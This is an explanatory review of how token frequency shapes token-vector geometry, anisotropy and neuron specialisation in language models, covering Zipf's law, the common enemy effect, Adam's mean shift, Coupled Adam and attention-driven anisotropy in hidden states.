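# Token frequency, representational geometry and neuron specialisation in language models

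## Token frequency, activation spaces and neurons

A language model predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. A token's frequency is its share of the training text, and the unigram distribution lists these shares for the whole vocabulary. The distribution is very uneven, since a few tokens make up most of any text and most tokens are rare.

A language model represents each token, and each position in the text, as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Researchers call the arrangement of these vectors the model's geometry. The model also contains neurons, small units that each add something to the vectors, and some neurons matter more for certain kinds of token than for others. Both the geometry and this specialisation vary with token frequency. It is much less clear whether frequency causes either of them, or whether one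 causes the other.

### Tokens and Zipf's law

Before training, a tokeniser splits the text into tokens. Byte-pair encoding, the most common method, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. Frequent words end up as single tokens, while many rare words stay split into several.

Zipf's law describes the frequencies that result: a token's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. With an exponent of exactly 1, the second most frequent token occurs half as often as the first, and the tenth a tenth as often. The shares have to add up to 1, so in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens the token of rank $r$ has the frequency

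$$p_r = \frac{1}{r\,H_V}, \qquad H_V = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{V}.$$

For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $H_V$ is about 11.4. The most frequent token therefore makes up about 8.8% of the text, and the 10,000th about 0.0009%. The 100 most frequent tokens make up 46% of the text, and the 40,000 least frequent, four fifths of the vocabulary, make up 14%.

Real text follows Zipf's law only roughly. Berman and Stapleton (2026), in *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers*, found that repeated merging brings token frequencies closer to the law, but the fit is good only in the broad middle of the ranking. The most frequent words occur more often than the law predicts, and the frequencies of the rarest words scatter because of sampling and subject matter. Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*,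 counted words in two large web collections and found that the 2,500 most frequent made up 74.4% of one and 75.5% of the other. The idealised formula gives 73.7% for the top 2,500 of 50,000 tokens.

A token is rare only relative to a particular tokeniser. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (Lopardo, Salim and colleagues, 2026) compares models with vocabularies from 259 to about 250,000 tokens. The same word can be one token in one of these vocabularies and several in another. Changing the vocabulary size also changes how uneven token frequencies are, even when the text stays the same. When Kim enlarged a vocabulary from 24,000 to 196,000 tokens, most of the added tokens were rare, because nearly all the frequent words were already single tokens.

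### From token to prediction

To predict what follows the text "The cat sat on the", a model first looks up each token in the input embedding, a table with one token vector per row. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of open models in which these vectors have 512 numbers in the smallest model and 5,120 in the largest. The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers, and its value after a given layer is the hidden state. Each coordinate of the hidden state is a dimension.

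A layer of a transformer, the standard design, has two parts that add to the hidden state. Attention brings in information from earlier positions. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately, and its output is a sum over neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i v_i + b, \qquad a_i = \phi(k_i \cdot x + c_i).$$

Here $x$ is the hidden state after a rescaling, $k_i$ holds the input weights of neuron $i$, $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function, and $b$ and $c_i$ are learned constants. The number $a_i$ is the neuron's activation and $v_i$ is its output vector. In a model with two dimensions, a neuron with activation 2 and output vector (0.5, −1) would add (1, −2) to the hidden state. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes $k_i$ as a pattern that the input matches to some degree and $v_i$ as the information the neuron writes when the input matches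 that pattern.

Neurons and dimensions are easy to confuse, partly because papers use the word "neuron" differently. *TopK Language Models* (2025) uses it for a dimension of the hidden state, while *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses it only for a coordinate of the MLP's activation vector, which is the more common meaning. In this second sense, each layer of the Pythia model with 410 million parameters has 4,096 neurons and 1,024 hidden-state dimensions, and a single neuron can change all 1,024 dimensions.

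After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state and takes its dot product with each vector in the output embedding, a second table with one vector per token. Each dot product is that token's score, or logit. Softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, $p_t = e^{z_t} / \sum_s e^{z_s}$. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes these final steps. Some models use one table for both input and output (tied embeddings). Pythia learns two separate tables (untied embeddings), so its input and output vectors can develop differently during training.

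A dot product equals the lengths of the two vectors times the cosine of the angle between them. A token's logit therefore rises when its output vector turns towards the hidden states that the model usually produces, or when the vector grows longer while the angle is below 90 degrees. A model with no separate constant for each token has to encode how common the token is somewhere in these vectors, which is one reason to expect frequency to affect their geometry.

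The cross-entropy loss at a position is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that ignored context and always predicted the unigram distribution would have a loss of 2.4 nats (units of the natural logarithm) on the top token of the worked case and 11.6 on the 10,000th. Context lowers both losses, but a large gap remains. In one of Kim's models, the loss averaged 3.8 nats on the 2,500 most frequent words and 10.2 on the 20,000 rarest. The frequent words still accounted for more than three quarters of the total loss because they occur so often.

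Training reduces this loss by gradient descent, which moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss on the current batch of text. Adam, the usual variant, scales each parameter's step using running averages of its gradient and squared gradient, so that parameters with small gradients still move. Weight decay shrinks every parameter by a tiny fraction at each step, 0.006% at the peak learning rate in Kim's experiments. A Pythia batch holds 2,097,152 tokens. Under the idealised law, the most frequent token would appear about 184,000 times in a batch, the 10,000th most frequent about 18 times and the 50,000th about 4 times, but weight decay would still shrink all three tokens' vectors at every step.

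Frequency affects what models predict. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared the predictions of 1,418 model checkpoints with simple word statistics. Early in training, the predictions correlated best with the frequency of single words. The correlation with word-pair frequency peaked later, followed by the correlation with triples, and so on. The order was the same in transformers and two other architectures.

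### Measuring geometry and specialisation

Geometry covers four properties of a set of vectors. Length is the square root of the sum of a vector's squared coordinates. Direction is usually compared using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Spread is how far the vectors scatter and over how many independent directions. When they mostly point in similar directions, researchers call this anisotropy. Overlap occurs when vectors that represent different features of the text are not at right angles. This must happen in superposition, where a model stores more features than it has dimensions. All four properties apply both to token vectors, which are fixed once training ends, and to hidden states, which change with context, but a result about token vectors may not hold for hidden states.

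A neuron is specialised if it matters more for one class of tokens than for others. Its activations alone cannot establish this, because a neuron may be strongly active on rare tokens while its output vector hardly changes the logits, or other neurons may have the same effect. Activation measures can also depend on token frequency by construction. *TopK Language Models* defines a unit's token entropy by summing its activation over all occurrences of each token, dividing by the length of the corpus, normalising the results to sum to 1 and taking their entropy. Low entropy is meant to indicate a selective unit. But if a unit had the same activation everywhere, its normalised values would equal the unigram distribution. In the worked case its entropy would be 7.6 nats, well below the maximum of 10.8, and it would look partly selective for frequent tokens.

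Ablation is the stronger test. It replaces a unit's activation with zero or with its average and measures how the output changes. *Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) uses the average, which shifts the MLP's output by $(\bar{a}_i - a_i)v_i$, and measures the change in loss on rare tokens. It takes the absolute change, so a neuron scores high whether ablating it harms or improves the prediction. This test sorts tokens by the model's prediction target, whereas token entropy sorts them by its most recent input.

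A large effect on rare tokens is not enough to show that a neuron specialises in them. If a disturbance lowers a token's logit by a small amount, the loss rises by that amount times $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's predicted probability. The loss rises by nearly the full amount when $p$ is 0.001 and by a tenth of it when $p$ is 0.9. Almost any damage to a model will therefore tend to raise the loss more on tokens that it predicts poorly, which are disproportionately rare. It makes sense to compare a neuron's effect with the effects of other neurons in the same layer.

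Specialised neurons need not be clustered. Liu and colleagues distinguish modular specialisation, in which neurons are clustered and have their own attention pathways, from distributed specialisation, in which scattered neurons act together within components that all tokens share. A difference in structure also doesn't prove a difference in function. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted the connections that a model needs for a copying task, using tokens of different frequencies. The resulting sets of connections were different but largely interchangeable.

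### Why frequency is hard to isolate

Frequent words differ from rare ones in many other ways. They tend to be shorter, which linguists call Zipf's law of abbreviation. *Direct and indirect evidence of compression of word lengths* (2023) reports this pattern in 46 languages from 14 families when length is measured as spoken duration. Rare tokens more often begin with a capital, because many are names. The most frequent words are mostly function words such as "the" and "of", which serve grammatical roles and appear in predictable places.

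Matching can remove some of this. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only lowercase whole words in Latin letters and chose sets with the same distribution of lengths, which left 703 tokens in each of four frequency bands. Only 97 lowercase tokens in the lowest band passed the filter, too few to match, so the main analysis left that band out. The rarest tokens are the hardest to control for, but they should also show the largest effect of rarity.

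Predictability is harder to match than length or capitals. Michaelov and colleagues explained up to 98% of the variance in models' word predictions with three measures: a word's frequency, its probability given the few words before it, and its similarity in meaning to the context. These measures overlap, though how much depends on the word vectors used to calculate similarity. One version of the similarity measure correlated with log frequency at 0.67 to 0.69, and another, built from different vectors, at only 0.34 to 0.35. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that rare words may get poorer vectors, in which case the similarity measure partly measures frequency.

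Another option is to rewrite the training text. In one condition, *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) replaces all function words of each grammatical category with a single word. This leaves only five distinct function words, each far more frequent than before, while the total number of function word occurrences stays the same. Another condition keeps the positions of function words but shuffles which word appears in each, so they no longer predict the phrase around them. Rewriting the text can therefore vary frequency and predictability separately, but only in an artificial language.

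### Four causal accounts

Any correlation between frequency, geometry and neurons is open to at least four explanations.

- Frequency shapes geometry, and geometry shapes neurons. Training would move frequent and rare tokens into different regions of the space, and neurons, whose activations depend on where the hidden state lies, would come to divide the work along the same lines. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) supports the first half. In Pythia and similar models, log frequency correlated at about −0.5 with the variance of a token's embedding, which the paper puts down to frequent tokens receiving more updates. In models trained to fill in masked words the correlation was about −0.2 at one size and 0.1 at another, so frequency can't be the whole story.

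- Neurons produce the geometry. A neuron that is active at nearly every position adds almost the same vector to every hidden state and makes them all more alike. A neuron active only around rare tokens moves those hidden states away from the rest. Gradients also pass back through the neurons during training, so they can influence the token vectors below them.

- Frequency drives both separately. Geometry and specialisation would then rise and fall together without either affecting the other, and a change to the geometry that left token frequencies alone would not disturb the neurons' roles.

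- Another property of words drives all of it. If predictability or word class is the real cause, the effects of frequency should fade once the comparison holds that property constant. They should also reappear between groups of words that differ in it but have equal frequencies.

More than one account could be right, for instance one for token vectors and another for hidden states.

### Models with public training data

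To tell these accounts apart, researchers need a model's training text and its checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Biderman and colleagues provide both with Pythia, a set of models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained every size on the same data in the same order for 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens. They saved 154 checkpoints of each, including ten in the first 512 steps, when predictions change fastest. They released tools that reconstruct every training batch, so anyone can count a token's exposure, the number of times it has appeared up to a given checkpoint.

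That count makes it possible to separate exposure from frequency. Under the idealised law, the token of rank 10,000 has appeared as often by the end of Pythia's training as the token of rank 100 had by step 1,430. At those points the two tokens' vectors have had equal exposure despite a hundredfold difference in frequency, although the rest of the model has changed a great deal in between. Biderman and colleagues also changed frequencies directly, by repeating the last 7% and the last 21% of training with most masculine pronouns switched to feminine ones. The model's measured gender bias fell. They studied only the model's behaviour, but the same method could also be used to study its geometry.

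The OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) extend this to larger sizes. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released models of 7 and 32 billion parameters with all intermediate checkpoints and the exact training text. The models trained first on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text and then on 100 billion with more mathematics, code and question answering, so a token's frequency depends on the training stage. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, adds a smaller suite on the Pythia pattern, with five sizes from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters and 1,707 checkpoints. Four fifths of its layers are recurrent instead of using full attention, so results from ordinary transformers may not carry over. The larger Olmicro models also trained on far more text than the smaller ones, up to 5.07 trillion tokens against 423 billion, so comparing sizes also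 means comparing levels of exposure.

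## How token frequency shifts token vectors in a common direction

The vectors in a trained output embedding usually share a large common component. If $e_i$ is the output vector of token $i$ and the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, the mean vector is

$$\mu = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V} e_i .$$

If the token vectors pointed in all directions equally, their mean $\mu$ would be close to zero. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, trained a model with 125 million parameters on 20 billion tokens and found that the length of $\mu$ was 82% of the average length of the token vectors. According to them, Daniel Biś, Maksim Podkorytov and Xiuwen Liu showed in 2021 that token vectors spread almost evenly around their mean. Explaining the anisotropy of token vectors therefore mostly requires explaining why their mean moves away from the origin.

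### Measures of anisotropy

For token vectors, the usual measure is an isotropy score. It adds up exponentiated dot products along a direction $c$ and compares the smallest total with the largest:

$$Z(c) = \sum_{i=1}^{V} e^{\,c\cdot e_i}, \qquad I = \frac{\min_c Z(c)}{\max_c Z(c)},$$

where $c$ runs over the unit eigenvectors of the matrix $\sum_i e_i e_i^\top$. A score of 1 means that no axis stands out. The four vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) give $Z \approx 5.1$ along both axes, so they score 1. Adding (1, 0) to each of them raises $Z$ to 13.8 along the first axis and leaves it at 5.1 along the second, and the score falls to 0.37. Doubling the shifted vectors lowers it again, to 0.14, although no angle between them has changed. The score depends on length as well as direction.

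For hidden states, most papers report the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen pairs. A common shift changes this average, but the lengths of the vectors do not affect it. If every vector is scaled to length 1, the average cosine over all pairs, including each vector paired with itself, equals the squared length of their mean. A third measure, IsoScore, uses only the covariance of the vectors, so a common shift does not change it. The token vectors that Biś and colleagues described would look anisotropic on the isotropy score and nearly isotropic on IsoScore.

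### The output-layer gradient

The shift starts in the last step of the model, where the final hidden state $h$ meets the output vectors. With logits $z_i = e_i \cdot h$ and $t$ as the correct next token, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L = -\ln p_t = -z_t + \ln \sum_s e^{z_s}.$$

Differentiating with respect to $z_i$ gives $p_i - \delta_{it}$, where $\delta_{it}$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. Since $z_i$ changes with $e_i$ at the rate $h$, the gradient for the token's vector is

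$$g_i = \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i} = -(\delta_{it} - p_i)\,h .$$

Each gradient descent step moves the correct token's vector in the direction of $h$, in proportion to $1-p_t$, and moves every other token's vector in the opposite direction, in proportion to that token's probability $p_i$. The vector of a token that makes up a millionth of the text moves in the direction of a hidden state once for every 999,999 times it moves away from one.

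### The older account

Gao, He and colleagues (2019) gave the first explanation based on those pushes in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*. In a transformer trained to translate English into German, they found that almost every pair of token vectors had a positive cosine similarity. Vectors from Word2Vec, an older method for learning word vectors, were spread around the origin. Gao and colleagues argued that rare tokens are so seldom correct that training pushes all their vectors away from most hidden states, and therefore in similar directions. Biś and colleagues later called this the common enemy effect.

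The argument is simplest for a token that never occurs in the training data. Reducing the dot product between its vector and any hidden state lowers the loss. If some direction has a negative dot product with every hidden state, extending the token's vector in that direction keeps lowering the loss, however long the vector becomes. Gao and colleagues proved that such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states, the smallest convex region containing them all, does not contain the origin. They also argued that layer normalisation, which rescales and shifts each hidden state, makes this likely.

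For a token that does occur, they split the loss into sentences without the token and a small share $\varepsilon$ of sentences with it. If the loss on the first part has curvature of at least $\alpha$, and the loss on the second has size below $B$ and curvature no lower than $-\beta$, then the token's best vector lies within a squared distance of

$$\frac{4\varepsilon B}{\alpha - \varepsilon(\alpha+\beta)}$$

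from the best vector for a token that never occurs, provided $\varepsilon < \alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. The bound goes to zero with $\varepsilon$. Two rare tokens are absent from nearly the same sentences, so they should end up close together. The proof holds all other parameters fixed, however, while in training the hidden states move too.

Yu, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, tested the idea by training a six-layer model on Wikipedia text while freezing the vectors of rare tokens, defined as the least frequent 20% of the vocabulary, at their starting values. This raised the isotropy score of the whole embedding from 0.293 to 0.739. Frozen vectors naturally stay spread out, so the score for the most frequent 30% of tokens, whose vectors were still trained, is better evidence. It rose from 0.426 to 0.840. Perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on the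 rare tokens worsened from 814 to 3,018.

Yu and colleagues then split a rare token's gradient into parts according to which token was correct at each position. Removing only the part from positions where another rare token was correct left isotropy at 0.317, close to the baseline. Most of the loss of isotropy therefore seemed to come from positions where a more common token was correct. The researchers introduced adaptive gradient gating, which scales down the part of the gradient from those positions according to how rarely the rare token has appeared in recent batches. Isotropy rose from 0.377 to 0.813 and perplexity on rare tokens fell from 439 to 75, while overall perplexity stayed at 15.51.

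### Why gradient descent keeps the mean fixed and Adam does not

The common enemy effect counts the pushes but leaves out their sizes. A rare token usually has a tiny predicted probability, so each push on it is tiny. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk added up the gradients over the vocabulary and found that they cancel:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{V} g_i = -\Big(1 - \sum_{i=1}^{V} p_i\Big)h = 0 .$$

The pull on the correct token's vector balances the combined pushes on the others, so the gradients sum to zero. Plain gradient descent multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate, so its updates also sum to zero and $\mu$ stays where it started, although individual vectors can still move far. Momentum, which averages past gradients, doesn't change this, because the averaged gradients still sum to zero across tokens.

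Adam breaks the cancellation. With $m_i$ for its running average of a token's gradient and $s_i$ for that of the squared gradient, called the second moment, it updates each coordinate by

$$-\eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{s_i}+\epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a very small constant. The averages $m_i$ still add up to zero over the vocabulary. Once Adam has divided each by a different number, they generally don't.

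The divisor depends on token frequency. If token $i$ has frequency $f_i$, its expected squared gradient is the average of two cases:

$$\mathbb{E}[g_i^2] = \mathbb{E}[h^2]\,\Big(f_i\,\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p_i)^2 \mid i=t\big] + (1-f_i)\,\mathbb{E}\big[p_i^2 \mid i\neq t\big]\Big).$$

This assumes that the size of the hidden state does not depend on the token. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured both conditional averages at ten checkpoints in each of three models. The average for positions where the token was correct had almost no linear relation to frequency ($R^2 = 0.003$), and the average for all other positions was roughly proportional to it ($R^2 = 0.92$). Both terms of the sum therefore grow in proportion to $f_i$. They also measured the second moment directly, and it fitted a straight line in frequency with an average $R^2$ of 0.85. A few very frequent tokens dominate such a fit, so it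 is weaker evidence about rare tokens, where the scaling matters most.

### One step and the average over many

A vocabulary of three tokens, with frequencies of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, is enough to show the effect. In this example, the model predicts exactly these probabilities and the first token is correct. The table shows each vector's update as a multiple of $h$, ignoring the learning rate and momentum and assuming the second moment is proportional to frequency.

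| Token | Frequency and predicted probability | Move under gradient descent | Square root of frequency | Move under Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.9 | +0.100 | 0.949 | +0.105 |
| B | 0.09 | −0.090 | 0.300 | −0.300 |
| C | 0.01 | −0.010 | 0.100 | −0.100 |
| Sum | | 0 | | −0.295 |

When token A is correct, as it is at nine positions in ten, Adam moves the mean vector by −0.098$h$, away from the hidden state. The Adam moves add up to +1.98$h$ when B is correct and +8.65$h$ when C is correct. Weighted by how often each case occurs, the sums for the three cases average to zero. If the hidden state were the same at every position, the predictions were accurate and each token's divisor were fixed, Adam would move the mean back and forth with no net change in the long run.

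A lasting shift occurs only if one of those conditions fails, and early in training the predictions are far from accurate. Suppose the model gives each of the three tokens a probability of one third. Gradient descent then moves their vectors by +0.57, −0.24 and −0.32 on average, and these moves still cancel. Dividing each move by the root mean square of that token's gradient gives +0.88, −0.65 and −0.96, which add up to −0.72, so the mean moves steadily away from $h$ until the predictions improve.

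The divisor also changes from step to step. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, derived an exact expression for what follows. At each step, Adam changes each coordinate of $\mu$ by

$$-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_i(d_i, m_i),$$

the covariance across the vocabulary between the averaged gradient $m_i$ and the factor $d_i$ by which Adam scales it. Kar explains the sign using a model that adds a learned constant to each token's logit. A token that has not occurred for a while has a small positive gradient, which lowers its constant. Its second moment has meanwhile decayed, so its scaling factor is large. The covariance is positive and the average constant falls.

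Kar also worked out that gradient descent, Shampoo and Muon keep the mean fixed, while Adam, Adafactor, Lion and sign descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient, do not. Shampoo and Muon rescale whole matrices of gradients instead of single coordinates. In a test with 512 classes, a quarter of which never occurred, the mean moved by no more than rounding error under the first group and by 0.36 to 1.4 under the second. Training runs that use Muon usually still train the output embedding with a version of Adam, so choosing Muon for the rest of the model doesn't remove the shift.

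### Coupled Adam

If unequal second moments cause the shift, making them equal should remove it. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk proposed Coupled Adam, which replaces each token's second moment in the embedding with the average over the vocabulary and trains every other parameter with ordinary Adam. Updates to token vectors keep Adam's overall scale, but rare tokens no longer get larger steps relative to their gradients.

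The main experiments used models with 125, 355 and 760 million parameters, each size trained separately on 5, 10 and 20 billion tokens of web text with three random seeds. Larger models, with 1.3 and 2.6 billion parameters, had one run per setting. All models used tied embeddings. The table shows results for the models trained on 20 billion tokens and for the larger models, with ordinary Adam before each arrow and Coupled Adam after it.

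| Parameters | Training tokens | Isotropy score | Test loss | Correlation of vector length with frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 20 billion | 0.10 → 0.83 | 3.03 → 2.97 | −0.66 → 0.77 |
| 355 million | 20 billion | 0.25 → 0.95 | 2.79 → 2.75 | −0.65 → 0.78 |
| 760 million | 20 billion | 0.28 → 0.94 | 2.68 → 2.65 | −0.64 → 0.81 |
| 1.3 billion | 26 billion | 0.50 → 0.96 | 2.433 → 2.448 | −0.41 → 0.74 |
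| 1.3 billion | 105 billion | 0.40 → 0.82 | 2.278 → 2.277 | −0.52 → 0.71 |
| 2.6 billion | 52 billion | 0.51 → 0.86 | 2.257 → 2.273 | −0.44 → 0.74 |
| 2.6 billion | 210 billion | 0.34 → 0.65 | 2.131 → 2.129 | −0.52 → 0.69 |

Coupled Adam increased isotropy in every setting. In the smallest model, the length of the mean vector fell from 82% of the average vector length to 3%. Rare tokens tended to have longer vectors than frequent tokens under Adam, but shorter ones under Coupled Adam. Cosine similarities between token vectors also matched human judgements of word similarity more closely, with the correlation rising from 0.05 to 0.57 in the 125-million-parameter model.

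The effect on loss is weaker. With less training data, both of the larger models did slightly worse under Coupled Adam. With four times as much data, their loss was lower by 0.001 and 0.002, in single runs. Better isotropy probably doesn't explain the lower loss in the small models. In a separate test, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk varied the step size of the embedding under Coupled Adam by a factor of 32. The isotropy score went from 0.97 to 0.01, yet the loss stayed between 2.97 and 2.99. At the lowest score, the length of the mean vector was only 6% of the vectors' average length, so the score had fallen mostly because the vectors were long.

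Coupled Adam left some of the shift. In the 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens, the length of the mean vector was still 14% of the average vector length. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that the tied embeddings are the cause, but did not test this. A tied vector also receives gradients from its use as an input, and these need not add up to zero. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk also trained the embedding of the 125-million-parameter model with gradient descent and momentum, which gave an isotropy score of 0.98 and a loss of 3.00 after 20 billion tokens.

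These experiments changed the optimiser but not the token frequencies. They show that Adam's separate scaling of each token is needed for most of the shift. The evidence that frequency sets this scaling comes from the measured second moments. Frequency alone can't determine the size of the shift, which varies enormously among models trained on similarly uneven text. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), a study of byte-based token vectors, compares six recent large models and reports about 60 times as much anisotropy in the token vectors of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as in those of the next most anisotropic model.

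### Why Adam helps with rare tokens

Adam's scaling, which shifts the mean of the token vectors, is also a reason to use it. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 model and divided the training text into ten equal groups by the frequency of the correct token. Gradient descent barely reduced the loss on the rarest tokens, while Adam reduced it in every group.

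They explain the difference with a simplified problem in which each token has its own parameter $w_k$, and the loss is the average of $\tfrac12 w_k^2$ weighted by token frequency. Gradient descent with step size $a$ leaves

$$w_k^{(n)} = (1 - a f_k)^n\, w_k^{(0)}$$

after $n$ steps. With a step size of 1 and the frequencies of the three-token example, 100 steps reduce the starting error to practically nothing for the most frequent token and to 0.008% for the second, but 37% of it remains for the rarest. A much larger step would make the frequent token's parameter unstable. Sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, moves every parameter at the same speed because the frequency cancels out of its update.

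Kunstner and colleagues tested whether uneven frequencies cause the gap between gradient descent and Adam by creating the same gap in image recognition, where gradient descent normally does well. They added about 10,000 rare classes, with five examples each, to a set of handwritten digits. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half of the data, while Adam learned both halves. But uneven frequencies aren't sufficient by themselves, because gradient descent also learns rare classes quickly if the inputs are nearly at right angles to each other.

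Coupled Adam gives up this advantage for token vectors, which may be why the larger models did worse after short training. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk attribute the result to the larger batches in those runs, which left fewer training steps for the same amount of text. The two explanations are compatible, since slow learning of rare tokens matters most when there are few steps. The published losses are averaged over all tokens, so they do not show which tokens the models predicted less well.

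Adam's treatment of rare tokens has a cost of its own. Kar showed that it can make a model underestimate them even after long training. When a rare token finally occurs, the large gradient immediately raises the second moment, which shrinks the upward step. The small downward steps during the following gap get a progressively smaller divisor. For a token that occurs at regular intervals, the predicted probability settles at a fraction

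$$\rho(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa}{2(e^{\kappa/2}-1)}$$

of the true frequency, where $\kappa$ is the gap between occurrences divided by the number of steps over which the second moment decays. Kar derived this for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, and found that momentum changes little. The fraction is 0.77 when $\kappa$ is 1 and 0.03 when $\kappa$ is 10. With a batch of 4,096 tokens and a common setting for the decay, $\kappa$ exceeds 1 for every token rarer than about 1 in 83,000. In a Pythia batch of about two million tokens, even the 50,000th token of an idealised Zipf vocabulary would occur several times, so the effect should be far smaller.

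This underestimation is separate from the common shift. In Kar's tests, AMSGrad, a variant of Adam, moved the mean vector almost as much as Adam did but left predictions for rare tokens nearly unbiased.

### Whether the shift affects predictions

Adding the same vector $u$ to every vector in an untied output embedding adds the same number, $u \cdot h$, to every logit, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. Gao and colleagues considered the narrow cone harmful because it seemed to limit what the embedding could express, but a pure shift like this does not limit it.

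Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) explain in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* that the shift can still cause numerical problems. The average logit equals $\mu \cdot h$, so a long mean vector can make all logits large, and computers round large numbers more coarsely. In their example, one logit is 128.5 and ten are 128. The token with the higher logit should have a probability of 0.142, but rounding 128.5 to 128 lowers it to 0.091.

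To correct this, they subtract the mean $\mu$ from every output vector after each training step. They trained models of 16 to 221 million parameters at seven learning rates and measured how far the loss exceeded its best value, averaged over those rates. In the largest untied model, subtracting the mean reduced this excess from 0.412 to 0.061, while z-loss, a standard penalty on large logits, reduced it to 0.109. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) suggests that the same drift of the mean may explain why output logits grew more at high learning rates and in longer training runs.

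With tied embeddings, the shift could in principle do harm, because the same vectors also feed the first layer. Weight decay counteracts the shift by pulling the mean back towards the origin. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk cite a 2024 study by Anemily Machina and Robert Mercer, who found that large Pythia models are more isotropic than comparable models and attributed this to Pythia's untied embeddings.

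### Hidden states and self-attention

Many papers use "anisotropy" to describe hidden states, which the derivation above does not cover. Readers can easily confuse evidence about hidden states with evidence about output vectors. The gradient $g_i$ acts on output vectors, while a hidden state is computed by all the layers below it.

*Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (Diehl Martinez, Goriely and colleagues, 2024), for example, changed the training target so that part of the credit for each correct token goes to tokens with a similar mix of grammatical roles. A rare verb then receives a small pull whenever another verb is the correct token. The targets still add up to 1, so the output gradients still sum to zero over the vocabulary.

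They trained an eight-layer model that fills in masked words on about 10 million tokens. To measure frequency bias, they had the model choose between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and compared its accuracy when the grammatical sentence had the more frequent words with its accuracy when that sentence had the rarer words. The gap was 9.8 percentage points at baseline. Giving half of the credit to similar tokens reduced the gap to −0.2 points and lowered the average cosine similarity of hidden states from 0.513 to 0.338. Another version, which started with more smoothing and reduced it during training, had the lowest similarity, 0.310, but a gap of 5.2 points.

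Across models and checkpoints from the second half of training, bias and anisotropy correlated at 0.73. The smoothing could have changed both directly, so the correlation does not show that either one causes the other. Spreading credit evenly over all tokens, regardless of grammar, also helped, lowering the similarity to about 0.40 and the bias to 2.7 points at the stronger of two settings.

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) directly challenge the frequency explanation in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*. They measured hidden states in models that read and predict characters or bytes, whose vocabularies have no long tail of rare words. In some layers, these models were at least as anisotropic as ordinary ones. Every layer of the speech models they tested had an average cosine similarity of 0.2 or more. Several image transformers were also anisotropic, while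 most convolutional image networks were not. Rare word tokens are therefore not necessary for anisotropic hidden states. However, characters and bytes also have uneven frequencies, so the comparison removes the long tail but does not make frequencies equal.

Godey and colleagues suggest attention as the cause instead. At each position, attention computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from every position by dot product, then turns the results into weights. Attention can give nearly all the weight to a few positions only if the dot products differ widely. In an untrained layer, adding the same vector to every input made the attention weights more concentrated. The outputs were also slightly more similar to each other than the inputs. In checkpoints of BERT, a model trained to fill in masked words, the average query and key drifted along a shared line during training, in the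 same direction in early layers and in opposite directions in late ones. Attention became more concentrated over the same period. The mechanism is plausible, but they did not prove that concentrated attention requires anisotropy, and they describe their results as correlational, not causal.

The variation in anisotropy across layers also suggests that token vectors are not its only source. In *The Shape of Learning*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues found that anisotropy in decoders, transformers that predict the next token, is highest in the middle layers. A shift inherited from the input embedding would be present from the first layer and would not by itself produce a peak in the middle.

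Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's account therefore explains something different from Godey and colleagues' account. Uneven token frequencies, acting through Adam, explain why the output vectors, and in a tied model the input vectors too, share a common component. Attention may explain why hidden states become similar even without a long-tailed vocabulary. The two effects can still reinforce each other. A tied embedding with a large mean gives every first-layer input a common component, and Godey and colleagues' untrained layer preserved such a component. The pushes on rare tokens, in turn, add up only if hidden states at different positions share a component. If the hidden states averaged to zero for every token, these pushes would largely cancel, and Adam's uneven scaling would have much less effect.

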